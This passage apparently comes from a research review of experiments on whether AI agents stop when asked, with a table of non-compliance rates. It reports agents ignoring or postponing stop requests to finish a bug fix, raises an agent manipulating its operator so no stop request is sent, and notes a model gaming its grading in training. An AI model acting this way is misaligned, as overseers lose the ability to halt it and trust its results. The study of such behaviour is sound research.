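| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

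Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests when it could not check who had sent them, and none when it could. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be doubt about the sender's authority. Qwen never obeyed a planted request, but it also often ignored genuine ones. Few of its objections on Terminal-Bench came after it had used the signature check.

The results give little support to the idea that a persistent agent will resist being stopped. In Liu and colleagues' test of long business jobs, Grok 4.6 completed far more of the largest jobs than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet both almost always stopped when a trusted operator asked. So at least one fairly persistent model stops readily, but two models are too few to settle the question, and their developers may have trained both specifically to stop.

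A small part of the non-compliance looks like what Soares describes. Another model sorted the refusals by the reasons the agents gave. In about 0.4% of all tests, the agent said the task came first. In others, it said it had nearly finished. Kimi confirmed that one request was genuine and still postponed stopping, because it had completed a repair but not yet submitted it. When it was told in a different request that the token budget was almost gone and that it should stop, Kimi decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. These explanations may not be the real causes, and in about half of the refusals on SWE-bench the agent gave no reason and kept working.

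For all three sources, the models complied most often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the results. We would expect this if the agents' targets came mostly from their instructions, since cancelling the task removes the reason to continue. The wording may have mattered in other ways too, because on SWE-chat the agents were almost as willing to stop for a message about a human overseer.

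An agent that wants to submit its bug fix before stopping is a nuisance, but it needn't have any larger ambition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would probably resist shutdown, but that this gives no reason to think an AI has such a goal.

Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that the agents had received in their instructions, so the results are little evidence about an AI with a standing goal from training. They also measured only what an agent did once a request arrived, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would score as perfectly compliant. The agents may also have known they were in a test. Other models, acting as judges, rated the programming records as almost certainly tests, but rated the SWE-chat sessions about as lifelike as real use.

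Evidence about interference with oversight bears more closely on preventive resistance. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.
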